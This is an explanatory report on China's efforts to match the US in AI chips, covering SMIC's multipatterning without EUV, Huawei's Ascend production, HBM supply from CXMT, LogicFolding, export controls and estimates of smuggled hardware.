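# Can China catch up with the US in AI chip design and manufacturing?

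## How AI chips are made, and what catching up would mean

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor that does the arithmetic for training and running AI models. The American company Nvidia designs the most widely used ones. Its main Chinese rival is Huawei, a maker of phones and network equipment that sells AI chips under the name Ascend. Since 2019 the United States and its allies have limited what Chinese firms can buy. They first cut off particular companies, and later restricted AI chips, the memory inside them and the machines that make them. People disagree about whether China can catch up anyway, partly because the evidence is patchy and partly because they mean different things by catching up.

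No company makes an AI chip alone. The work passes along a chain of specialists, and China has a candidate for almost every link.

| Step | Leader on the US side | Leading Chinese firm |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia (US) | Huawei |
| Lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | SMEE and SiCarrier, both far behind |
| Making the logic die | TSMC (Taiwan) | SMIC |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix (South Korea) | CXMT |
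| Packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | JCET, SJ Semiconductor |
| Software | Nvidia's CUDA | Huawei's CANN |

### From design to software

Engineers at Nvidia or Huawei design an AI chip's circuits and send the plan to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. The engineers put most of their effort into the logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. "Chip" can mean one die or the finished package, which may hold several dies and their memory. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing power, a logic die's performance depends on how many arithmetic units it holds, how fast they run and how well the rest of the package keeps them supplied with data. Good design helps with all three, but the number of units that fit on the die depends largely on the foundry.

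Foundries print circuits onto silicon wafers with light, layer by layer. The finer the lines, the more transistors fit into a square millimetre. Each generation of manufacturing, or process node, has a name such as "7 nm" or "5 nm", which is a label and no longer a measured length. What does limit the width of a line is optics:

smallest line = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens takes in, and k is a factor that engineers cannot push below about 0.25 in a single exposure. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193 nm light, and the best of them print lines of about 38 nm. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm light and print lines of about 13 nm. Only ASML sells EUV machines. TSMC, which makes Nvidia's dies, has many of them. SMIC, which makes Huawei's dies, relies on multipatterning, printing one layer in several DUV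 steps. Every extra step takes machine time and adds a chance of error, and SMIC's process still has only about half the transistor density of the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips, by Epoch AI's figures. The Chinese toolmakers Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) and SiCarrier, a Shenzhen firm with ties to Huawei, hope to replace ASML. Epoch AI thinks advanced Chinese lithography machines are unlikely before 2030.

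Some dies come out broken. The share that works is the yield, and in the simplest model, where defects land at random, it falls exponentially with the area of the die:

yield = e^(−D × A)

Here D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the die's area in square centimetres. If D were 0.2, a value picked only for illustration, 45% of 400 mm² dies would work, but only 26% of 665 mm² dies. Huawei's Ascend 910C of 2025 had two dies of about 665 mm², while its Ascend 950 of 2026 has two of about 400 mm². The smaller dies have less room for arithmetic circuits, but Epoch AI suspects that Huawei shrank them to improve yield.

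AI chips carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies placed right beside the processor, because a fast processor is of little use while it waits for data. Memory matters most when a system generates an answer ("decode"), because it has to fetch the model's stored weights again and again. Processing the user's prompt ("prefill") depends less on memory, because the system does much more arithmetic on each piece of data it fetches. South Korea's SK Hynix leads in HBM, and the other large suppliers are Samsung, also South Korean, and the American firm Micron. CXMT, China's biggest memory maker, is only starting to produce HBM in quantity. Epoch AI considers HBM supply the tightest limit on Huawei's AI chip production at present.

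Packaging combines logic dies and memory into one unit. A single logic die cannot be much larger than 850 mm², so designers set several side by side on an interposer, a slab of silicon full of fine wiring, and put the memory stacks next to them. Nvidia's Blackwell has two large dies and eight HBM stacks. If each of these ten parts were attached correctly 99% of the time, about one package in ten would still fail, and its good parts would be lost too. Packaging is especially important to Huawei because it cannot get denser dies, and bigger packages are the obvious other way to increase performance.

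Software comes last. Programmers use Nvidia's chips through CUDA and Huawei's through CANN, which Huawei first released in 2018, about a decade after CUDA appeared. Such software splits a job among many chips and keeps them all busy. Epoch AI reports that the choice of program for running a model can change real performance more than tenfold on the same hardware. A data sheet therefore gives a chip's maximum performance, and Huawei's customers probably get a smaller share of that maximum than Nvidia's do.

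### One country against an alliance

"The US" here is shorthand for a supply chain that spans several countries. Nvidia designs chips and develops software for them, but it owns no chip factory. It depends on Taiwan's TSMC to make and package its dies and on Korean firms for most of its memory. TSMC depends on the Dutch firm ASML's EUV machines, which contain mirrors from Zeiss in Germany and light sources from an ASML subsidiary in San Diego.

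The US holds this group together partly by law. Its "foreign direct product" rules apply US export controls to goods that foreign companies make abroad with American technology, so they can stop a Taiwanese foundry from serving a Chinese customer. China is trying to reproduce domestically what its rivals do across several countries. The alliance's lead could also shrink if a member stopped cooperating, even if China made no progress.

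### Four meanings of "catching up"

**Equal performance per chip** compares one package with another, and the gap depends on the measure. By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's B300 has nearly seven times the peak arithmetic speed of Huawei's Ascend 950, but only twice the memory bandwidth of the better 950 model. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind through 2030, but it expects the ratio between the leader's performance and Huawei's to grow for much of that time, because the leader is improving too.

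**Equal total output** means matching performance per chip multiplied by the number of chips, so a country could in principle make up for weak chips by producing many of them. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, named after an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022. Epoch AI calculates it by dividing a chip's total processing performance (TPP) by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. TPP is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second times the number of bits in each operation. By this measure, Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at under 4% of Nvidia's. The measure ignores memory and software, so it tends to overrate chips with poor software and underrate chips whose strength is bandwidth.

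**Self-sufficiency** would mean that China could make its chips with no foreign parts and, in the strict sense, no foreign machines either. This is separate from quality and quantity. The Ascend 910C was Huawei's best chip of 2025, but a teardown cited by Epoch AI found Taiwanese logic dies and Korean memory inside. The United States isn't self-sufficient either, but it has less need to be, since nobody is cutting it off from TSMC.

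**Enough chips for China's own AI firms** is the loosest standard and, for companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, probably the one that matters most. Any chip counts, whether it is made by Huawei, sold by Nvidia under licence, smuggled, or rented in a data centre abroad. The smuggled share may be large. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. Its public evidence is trade data, in which China reports 75 times as much server value coming from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending there. Part of that gap arises because China records the country of origin while Taiwan records the immediate destination, and the category includes ordinary servers. The prices are stronger evidence, because servers in the Malaysian and Indonesian trade average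 350,000 to 450,000 dollars each, which suggests AI hardware. The 1.5-gigawatt total rests on SemiAnalysis's own data, which outsiders cannot check.

These four standards can move in opposite directions. Smuggled Korean memory raises Huawei's output but makes it less self-sufficient. Nvidia sales to China help Chinese AI developers but may take orders away from Huawei. Many of the disagreements in later sections come from mixing up these standards. Two people can both have their facts right when one says that China has caught up because its laboratories train good models, and the other says that it is hopelessly behind because Huawei produces a few per cent as much computing power as Nvidia.

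### The controls

An export control requires a seller to get a government licence, which the government may refuse. In the US the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, writes most of the rules on chips. The main steps have been these:

- May 2019: The US puts Huawei on its Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to sell it American technology.
- 2019: The Dutch government, under US pressure, withholds the licence ASML needs to ship an EUV machine to China.
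- 2020: A US rule stops foundries that use American tools from making Huawei's designs without a licence, and Huawei loses TSMC.
- October 2022: The US restricts sales to China of advanced AI chips and of the tools to make them.
- October 2023: New rules cover more chips and reach Chinese companies' subsidiaries anywhere in the world.
- December 2024: The US restricts sales of HBM to China.
- April to July 2025: Washington blocks Nvidia's H20, a chip weakened to fit the earlier limits, then reverses itself.
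- January 2026: Washington opens the door to Nvidia's stronger H200, case by case.
- 19 November 2026: The US restricts Chinese firms' use of American chips in data centres abroad.

The 2023 change tied the licence requirement to where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *more products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*), so a Chinese firm could no longer avoid the rules by ordering through a foreign branch. Under the H200 rule (Federal Register, 2026), the exporter must certify that the US has enough of the chip, that production for China will not take foundry capacity from American customers, and that the recipient has adequate security. An independent laboratory in the US must also test the product.

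The November 2026 rule deals with renting chips. The Bureau said in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could therefore lawfully use them remotely in, say, Malaysia.

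A seller now needs a licence for that if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit also applies across linked sites, and that a data centre which takes on such customers later needs a licence too. Since an H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, the limit is roughly 750 H100s, or about three of Nvidia's 72-chip B300 racks. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, so the rule covers projects far below that scale. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media. Nanos and colleagues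 note that Chinese companies may still build data centres inside the US and use them from abroad.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to export advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American-owned companies there are exempt if the exporter files reports.

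Its third part covers foundries, so it directly affects Chinese chip design. Since January 2025, a foundry has had to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip unless it can show otherwise. It could show this if the designer was on an approved list or, for other designers, if a trusted packaging firm confirmed that the finished chip had fewer than a set number of transistors. The November rule reduces the options for unapproved designers, depending on where they or their parent companies are located. The aim is to stop Chinese firms from getting advanced chips made through shell companies in third countries, according to 이 (2026) in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, an article in South Korea's *Electronic Times*. Korean foundries and packagers fear losing business.

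Congress may soon add to US export controls on China. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move to include three new measures in the annual defence bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the plan needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The main measure, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months. As of 5 December 2026 it was not yet law, and the H200, a generation older, remained available to Chinese buyers case by case.

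## What teardowns and machines show about Chinese chipmaking

SMIC has no EUV machines, yet since at least 2022 it has sold chips with circuits too fine for a DUV machine to print in one exposure. The best public evidence of how it does this comes from teardowns, in which a laboratory cuts a chip open and measures it under an electron microscope. A teardown shows what a factory can make but not how many chips it threw away, so its costs and possible output remain largely guesswork.

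### Finer lines without EUV

Chipmakers describe how tightly lines sit by their pitch, the width of one line plus the gap beside it. The 38 nm lines of the best DUV machines, with equal gaps between them, have a pitch of about 76 nm. To get below that, SMIC uses the printed lines as scaffolding:

1. The DUV machine prints temporary ridges, and another tool coats them with a thin film.
2. An etching tool strips the film from the flat surfaces but leaves it standing on both sides of each ridge.
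3. A further etch removes the ridges. Two thin walls now stand where there was one ridge, so the pitch has halved.

This is called double patterning. If the factory treats the walls as new ridges and repeats the steps, it gets quadruple patterning, which can in principle reach a pitch of 19 nm.

SemiAnalysis's teardown team found signs of both methods in the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone chip that SMIC makes on N+3, its newest process. *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) reports that the transistors' fins (thin upright strips of silicon that carry current) stand about 32 nm apart, which fits a printed pitch of 128 nm halved twice. The lowest layer of wiring has a pitch of 32.5 nm and also needs quadruple patterning. The two layers above it, at 38 and 40 nm, are about as fine as double patterning allows.

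This process is expensive. The walls form closed loops around the ridges, so the DUV machine has to be used again to cut them into separate lines, with another mask that must line up with the earlier pattern to within a few nanometres. The extra steps reduce the number of wafers the same machines can finish each day, and small misalignments add up. Some of the resulting unevenness is visible in the Kirin 9030, whose lowest wires alternate between roughly 21.5 and 24 nm in width.

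TSMC was already mass-producing 7 nm chips this way, without EUV, by 2018, as the Washington think tank CSIS notes in *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*. TSMC then moved to EUV, which is faster and more reliable, while SMIC has had to keep trying to get more out of DUV.

### Inside Huawei's chips

In September 2023 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, opened Huawei's new Mate 60 Pro phone. It found a processor, the Kirin 9000S, that SMIC had made on its 7 nm-class N+2 process. SMIC's earlier N+1 process had produced chips for mining cryptocurrency, which are easier to make because they lack dense memory. US rules had aimed to keep SMIC from making anything more advanced than 10 nm.

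CSIS accepted that this was a real breakthrough, but not that SMIC had become independent of foreign toolmakers. Industry experts told CSIS in 2023 that all of China's toolmakers together could supply less than a tenth of the types of advanced machine that a 7 nm factory needs, though the share is probably higher now. Taking the phone apart could not show whether SMIC was independent, because you can't tell from a finished chip who built the machines that made it.

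SMIC's next process, N+3, appeared in late 2025 in Huawei's Kirin 9030. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified the process and described it as "significantly less scaled" than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. A week later, TechInsights' *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro* (2025) described N+3's performance as "approaching 5nm-class". The two descriptions are compatible if the first is about size and the second about speed, but TechInsights sells the underlying measurements only to subscribers. It also sells only to subscribers its later *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis*, which reconstructs the whole set of masks and would be the best outside guide to how much work N+3 takes.

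In figures published by SemiAnalysis, Ahmad and Wagner put the density of SMIC's N+3 process at 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly above the 107.7 million of TSMC's N6, an older process that, unlike N+3, uses EUV. They calculated density from the sizes of two common building blocks of logic, so this is a fair comparison of the processes themselves. SMIC reached that density partly through quadruple patterning and partly through layout techniques, such as placing a transistor's electrical contact directly on top of its gate instead of to one side.

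Apple's low-power core does 20% more integer work than Huawei's fastest core while drawing 1 watt instead of 4.5. Apple has both a newer TSMC process and a better core design, and the teardown can't fully separate their effects. Still, Ahmad and Wagner rank Huawei's chip with three-year-old Android flagships, which gives little support to the "5nm-class" label. SemiAnalysis and TechInsights both place N+3 short of TSMC's 5 nm, and their agreement is reassuring because SemiAnalysis is setting up its laboratory as a rival to TechInsights.

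The Ascend 910C matters more for AI. TechInsights (2025) confirmed in August that it had obtained and analysed one, but again released the details only to subscribers. Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C* reports that its dies came from TSMC and its memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Epoch AI traces the dies to about $500 million of 7 nm wafers that Huawei bought from TSMC in 2024 through a company called Sophgo. The 910C is therefore poor evidence that SMIC can make large AI dies. A teardown of a few samples also can't show what share of 910Cs contain SMIC dies instead.

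Epoch AI relies on Huawei's specifications and a purported photograph for the newer Ascend 950. Most of the physical evidence about SMIC therefore comes from phone chips, which are about a third of the area of one Ascend 950 die.

### From density to working dies

| Process | Million transistors per mm² | EUV | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC N6 | 108 | Yes | Several generations old |
| SMIC N+3 | 113 | No | In production |
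| SMIC N+4 | 138 | No | Projection |
| SMIC N+5 | 164 | No | Projection |
| TSMC N3P | 224 | Yes | Used for Nvidia's Rubin |

N+4 and N+5 are Ahmad and Wagner's estimates of what SMIC could do without EUV. N+4 would roughly match TSMC's 5 nm process but require quadruple patterning on more layers. N+5 would also move the power wiring to the back of the wafer, which requires new machines and new steps. Each change looks feasible alone, but together they leave less and less margin for error. Meanwhile, Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep about twice SMIC's density, with a 1.6 nm-class process by 2028 and a 1.4 nm-class one by 2029.

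Density matters only if the dies work, but SMIC doesn't publish its yields, and outside assessments conflict. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) concluded in March that N+3 would not be viable for data-centre chips because dies that large would yield too poorly. In May, TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) argued that smaller dies joined by advanced packaging could reach reasonable yields and large volumes. Neither summary gives a yield figure. Much of the disagreement comes from the different die sizes they consider.

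A worked example shows how much size matters. Epoch AI supposes that 70% of Huawei's 137 mm² Kirin 9020 dies work. This is an assumption for the sake of illustration, and nobody outside SMIC and Huawei knows the real number. Turning the yield formula around gives the density of defects:

D = −ln(0.70) ÷ 1.37 cm² ≈ 0.26 defects per cm²

The same D then gives the yield, e^(−D × A), of larger dies:

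| Die area | Example | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| 137 mm² | Kirin 9020 | 70% (assumed) |
| 400 mm² | Ascend 950 | 35% |
| 665 mm² | Ascend 910C | 18% |
| 800 mm² | Near the maximum size | 12% |

Ignoring waste at the edges, a standard 300 mm wafer has room for about 106 dies of 665 mm², of which 19 would work, or 177 dies of 400 mm², of which 62 would work. Each Ascend package needs two dies, so one wafer would supply enough for 9 packages of the 910C's size or 31 of the 950's. The smaller package holds 40% less logic, but a wafer of the smaller dies produces about twice as much working silicon. That fits Epoch AI's suspicion about why Huawei shrank the dies.

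Real yields could be higher or lower than these. The formula doesn't account for designers switching off a faulty core and selling the rest of the die, which can raise the yield. But the Kirin 9020 uses the older N+2 process, and N+3 has more steps in which something can go wrong.

SMIC may not stay the only Chinese firm with this know-how. Ahmad and Wagner report that it is licensing N+2 and N+3 to the foundry group Hua Hong because the government directed it to. A second producer would add capacity but face the same constraints.

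### Chinese lithography machines

China is trying to replace ASML's machines at two levels. The nearer goal is immersion DUV, which SMIC relies on for its finest layers. These machines use a film of water between the lens and the wafer to raise the numerical aperture. Li (2026) reported in July, in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, that production of Chinese-designed machines had begun and that they were moving towards limited commercial use. They would make China more self-sufficient, but they would not let SMIC print finer features than it does today. They would also have to align multiple exposures as accurately as ASML's machines do before SMIC could rely on them for multipatterning.

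*China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that Ahn Jin-ho, who studies EUV at Hanyang University in Seoul, is sceptical of such announcements. Ahn said China caused a stir with a home-made 193 nm machine a few years ago, but Ahn has yet to hear of any factory using it for mass production.

EUV is much harder. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine that generated EUV light but had not produced a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in April 2025 that China would need many years to develop the technology.

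In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a separate EUV light source with an output of just over 15 watts. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reports that 90% of its components are domestic and that a commercial product is three to five years away. ASML's light source produced 250 watts in 2018. Exposing the light-sensitive coating on a wafer takes a fixed dose of light, so a source with a seventeenth of the power needs about 17 times as long. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, identifies long-term stability as the other big engineering problem, since a factory needs steady, uninterrupted light for months.

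A light source is also only one part of the machine. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine has to direct it through a vacuum with mirrors instead of lenses. Even an excellent mirror reflects only about 70% of the light, so less than 3% is left after ten reflections. The mirrors have to be smooth almost to the width of an atom. The stage that carries the wafer must move quickly and stop within about a nanometre of the right place, and the masks and coatings have to suit EUV. Even with a working machine, a chipmaker needs years of practice to get good yields.

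The experts Jo interviewed doubt China can build a viable EUV machine within the next decade. Ahn thinks the publicity is partly meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless, and Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University points out that state-funded projects are under pressure to show results. Both are reasons to discount the announcements, but they don't show that the prototypes are fake. On this evidence, China looks unlikely to have a viable machine before 2030, and the range of possible dates after that is wide.

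### Memory from CXMT

Some of the Mate 80 Pro Max phones that Ahmad and Wagner opened contained ordinary memory from CXMT, packaged in November 2025. This memory matched CXMT's fourth-generation process, about one generation behind the Samsung memory in the cheaper Mate 80 Pro. So CXMT can make decent memory dies in quantity. For HBM, it must also make larger dies that are harder to make, thin them, stack eight or more and connect them vertically.

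The latest generations of HBM are HBM3, HBM3E and HBM4. In June 2026, CXMT was still struggling to produce a steady supply of eight-layer HBM3, according to Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, another SemiAnalysis report. They estimate that about 35% of the memory dies work and about 70% of the stacks made from good dies work, so only about a quarter of the silicon ends up in usable HBM. CXMT has not confirmed these modelled figures.

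Wang and colleagues think stacking is the main obstacle, because thin dies crack, warp and bond badly. Taller stacks are more likely to fail. If 70% of eight-layer stacks work and each layer is equally likely to fail, only about 59% of twelve-layer stacks would work. The leading firms also have trouble with twelve-layer HBM4, but they are two generations ahead.

CXMT may skip HBM3 and go straight to HBM3E, which its customers will want in 2027. Wang and colleagues also expect Huawei and CXMT to make up the difference in bandwidth with a custom design that departs from the industry standard. That could make each stack faster but wouldn't stop dies from cracking. For now, the lack of EUV is less of a handicap in memory than in logic, since Micron made its equivalent of CXMT's next memory process without it. CXMT seems to be held back more by inexperience, which it can overcome with time and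 practice.

### Stacking logic instead of shrinking it

LogicFolding is Huawei's way to compensate for the lack of EUV. It splits a circuit across two dies and bonds them face to face, fusing the copper pads on one to those on the other. This fits more transistors into each square millimetre of the package. Signals can also pass vertically between the dies instead of crossing one, and the shorter wires reduce delay and power use.

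The first chip to use LogicFolding, the Kirin 9050 Pro, went on sale in October 2026 in the Mate 90 Pro Max phone. Huawei claims 55% more transistor density on the same process node and 66% less power for the part of the chip that runs AI (Li, 2026, *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test*).

Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* describes how the video channel Geekerwan had a laboratory slice the chip open. The upper of its two dies does the computing and appears to come from SMIC's N+3 process. The lower die holds cache memory and input-output circuits and appears to come from N+2, though neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed this. Die photographs by the analysis firm Kurnal Insights, reproduced in 凤凰网's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026), show that each die measures about 121 mm².

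Downing (2026), in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*, questions how much logic is actually stacked, since the lower die is mostly cache. The American chipmaker AMD already sells processors with cache on a separate bonded die. Bùi replies in effect that Huawei's version goes further, because each major block spans both dies, with its cache directly beneath the units that use it. Both descriptions fit the images. The distinction matters for AI chips because moving cache to the lower die gives arithmetic circuits more room but doesn't double it.

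The density figures also need care. By Huawei's count, 凤凰网 reports, density rose from 155 million transistors per square millimetre in the previous Kirin to 238 million. Huawei divides the transistors in both layers by the area of one. Divided by the silicon actually used, 238 million becomes 119 million, which is less than before. Stacking saves space in the package, but it takes more of SMIC's wafers to make the same number of transistors. (Huawei's 155 million is higher than the 113 million that SemiAnalysis measured for N+3 because the two use different counting methods.)

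The chip seems difficult to make. *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones* (Chu, 2026), an article in China's state-run *Global Times*, lists other Kirin chips for the two cheaper models. An analyst cited by 凤凰网 infers that few of the finished packages work, although Huawei could also be saving its best chip for its most expensive phone. The brokerage Bernstein is more positive, estimating that Huawei has cut Apple's lead in phone chips from about four years to three.

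Huawei plans to bring LogicFolding to its AI chips with the Ascend 990 in 2030. A phone chip draws perhaps 10 watts and an Ascend draws hundreds, so heat will be much harder to remove. Yield is the other difficulty. Epoch AI believes that LogicFolding depends mostly on machines that bond whole wafers, so bad dies can't be removed first. On the illustrative numbers above, 49% of stacked pairs of phone-sized dies would work, but only 12% of pairs the size of the Ascend 950's dies would, before counting bonding failures.

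The Chinese memory maker YMTC already uses this kind of bonding, and US export controls don't cover most of the machines for it. The controls do cover tools that fill the vertical copper connections, and Huawei will need more of these connections if it goes beyond two layers.

LogicFolding can therefore replace part of what EUV provides. It puts more transistors in a package and shortens the wires between them, but SMIC's process still determines each transistor's size and power use. Huawei's rivals can stack dies too. Ahmad and Wagner calculate that, on their own scale, Huawei's 2031 target is 295 million transistors per square millimetre and AMD's MI450X, a stacked AI chip of 2026, reaches 460 million. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's Feynman in 2028, two years before the first folded Ascend, and it will reportedly stack dies from TSMC's 1.6 nm-class process.

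## How many AI chips China can make, and how good they are

Whatever yields SMIC gets, a logic die is not yet an AI chip. To estimate how many chips China can finish, analysts count each part and see which runs out first:

finished chips = packaging yield × the smaller of (logic dies ÷ dies per chip) and (HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip)

Huawei's Ascend 910C uses two dies and eight HBM stacks. If Huawei had a million good dies but only two million stacks, it could build at most 250,000 chips, and half the dies would be left over.

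### Plenty of dies, too little memory

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a SemiAnalysis report, used this method to estimate that Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls, and that China had stockpiled 13 million HBM stacks. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of the stacks, including 7 million in the month between the US announcing its HBM controls in December 2024 and enforcing them. The dies were enough for about 1.45 million 910Cs and the memory for about 1.6 million, so the stockpiles were well matched. But SMIC could make more dies, while CXMT had barely started making HBM.

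Patel and colleagues expected SMIC's advanced lines to process 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. At the illustrative yield of 31 Ascend 950s per wafer, a million chips would need about 32,000 wafers, or roughly half a month's output. But the same lines also make phone chips, and dies may be scarcer than this estimate suggests. Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, said in September 2026 that China's advanced chip capacity still could not keep up with demand, according to Huxiu's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026).

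The SemiAnalysis forecast for 2026 was half right. Patel and colleagues thought that CXMT would make about 2 million HBM stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, and that without more foreign memory Huawei's total output would fall from 805,000 chips in 2025. Epoch AI now estimates that Chinese HBM will support about 240,000 Ascends in 2026. The match is partly luck, because the newer Ascend 950DT needs only four stacks. But Epoch AI expects total output to nearly double, to 1.5 million:

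| Chip | Number in 2026 | Memory | H100-equivalents per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Ordinary low-power memory, probably from CXMT | 0.5 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled HBM | 0.8 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese firm | 0.5 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 0.5 |

Half of these chips use a kind of memory that Patel and colleagues had dismissed as too slow for leading models. Huawei avoided this problem by selling the 950PR mainly for prefill, which needs less memory bandwidth.

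The HBM stockpile also lasted longer than expected. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80% of the 13 million stacks, or about 166 million gigabytes. Huawei used about 122 million gigabytes to make some 300,000 older 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs, allowing for packages that failed. The rest is enough for 280,000 more 910Cs, and Epoch AI adds another 150,000 910Cs to account for HBM smuggled in during 2025.

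The smuggling figures are the weakest part of the model. CoAsia and Faraday, two distributors of Samsung products, allegedly sent HBM to China attached to non-functional chips. Epoch AI assumes their unusually high revenue came from smuggled memory, estimates the amount at $15 per gigabyte, and assigns 80% of it to Huawei. It warns that the result is only a scenario. Patel and colleagues believed in September 2025 that this route had closed.

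The total of 1.5 million may also be too high. It matches a *Wall Street Journal* report of what Huawei expected to ship, and the figure of 750,000 950PRs is also Huawei's plan. Huxiu reports that in autumn 2026 Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said few 950PRs had reached the market and large deliveries of 950DT systems would start around the turn of the year. Some of the chips in the table may therefore not reach customers until 2027.

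### Why different counts give different totals

The 1.5 million Ascends in Epoch AI's estimate have the computing power of 880,000 H100s. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Nvidia would thus ship about 4 times as many chips, each about 7 times as powerful on average, for roughly 26 times the total computing power. Huawei's share of just under 4% would rise to only 6% at the end of the uncertainty range most favourable to it.

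*China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, reaches similar shares using round-number assumptions. In the more generous scenario, Huawei makes 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, yet the total computing power it produces falls from 5% of Nvidia's to 2%. The other scenario halves Huawei's production, and the share drops to 1% by 2027. Both assume that Huawei will still be making only Ascend 950s in 2027, which now looks too pessimistic. Even so, the comparison shows that doubling the number of Ascends changes Huawei's share by only a few percentage points.

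US officials gave a much lower count. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department's under secretary in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 Ascends that year. Patel and colleagues rejected that number as far too low. The estimates differ partly because people count different things:

| Count | Number |
|---|---|
| Ascend dies obtained from TSMC by 2025 | 2.9 million |
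| Finished Ascends in 2025 (SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI) | about 800,000 |
| Ascends in 2025 (US Commerce Department) | at most 200,000 |
| Finished Ascends in 2026, with any memory (Epoch AI) | 1.5 million |
| Finished Ascends in 2026 with Chinese HBM (Epoch AI) | 240,000 |

Counting dies overstates the number of finished chips, because each 910C needs two dies and some dies never get memory. Counting only chips with domestic HBM gives a sixth of the total for 2026. Kessler's figure would be easier to reconcile with the others if it covered only what factories in China could make, without TSMC's dies, but the department has not published its method. Even specialists mix up these counts. McGuire attributes to SemiAnalysis an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025, but SemiAnalysis's own total for that year was 805,000. The lower estimate is close to its forecast of what CXMT's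 memory could support in 2026.

### With Chinese memory alone

Stockpiles run out, and governments can crack down on smugglers. Epoch AI therefore also models what Huawei could make with HBM from CXMT and XMC alone, and splits the gap with Nvidia into two parts:

gap in computing power = ratio of usable HBM × ratio of computing power per gigabyte

This gives nearly 200 times (73 × 2.7) for 2026 and about 100 times (11 × 9) for 2028. The 2028 figure would put Huawei's output at just under a million H100-equivalents.

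The first factor shrinks because CXMT is expanding quickly. SemiAnalysis expects its HBM production to rise from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI assumes that yields will improve too. The second factor grows because Nvidia is increasing its chips' computing power faster than Huawei can. By 2028, an Ascend would have only a ninth as much computing power per gigabyte of memory as an Nvidia chip, so each extra gigabyte would help Huawei less. Huawei could add more logic per gigabyte, but then it might run short of SMIC's wafers instead.

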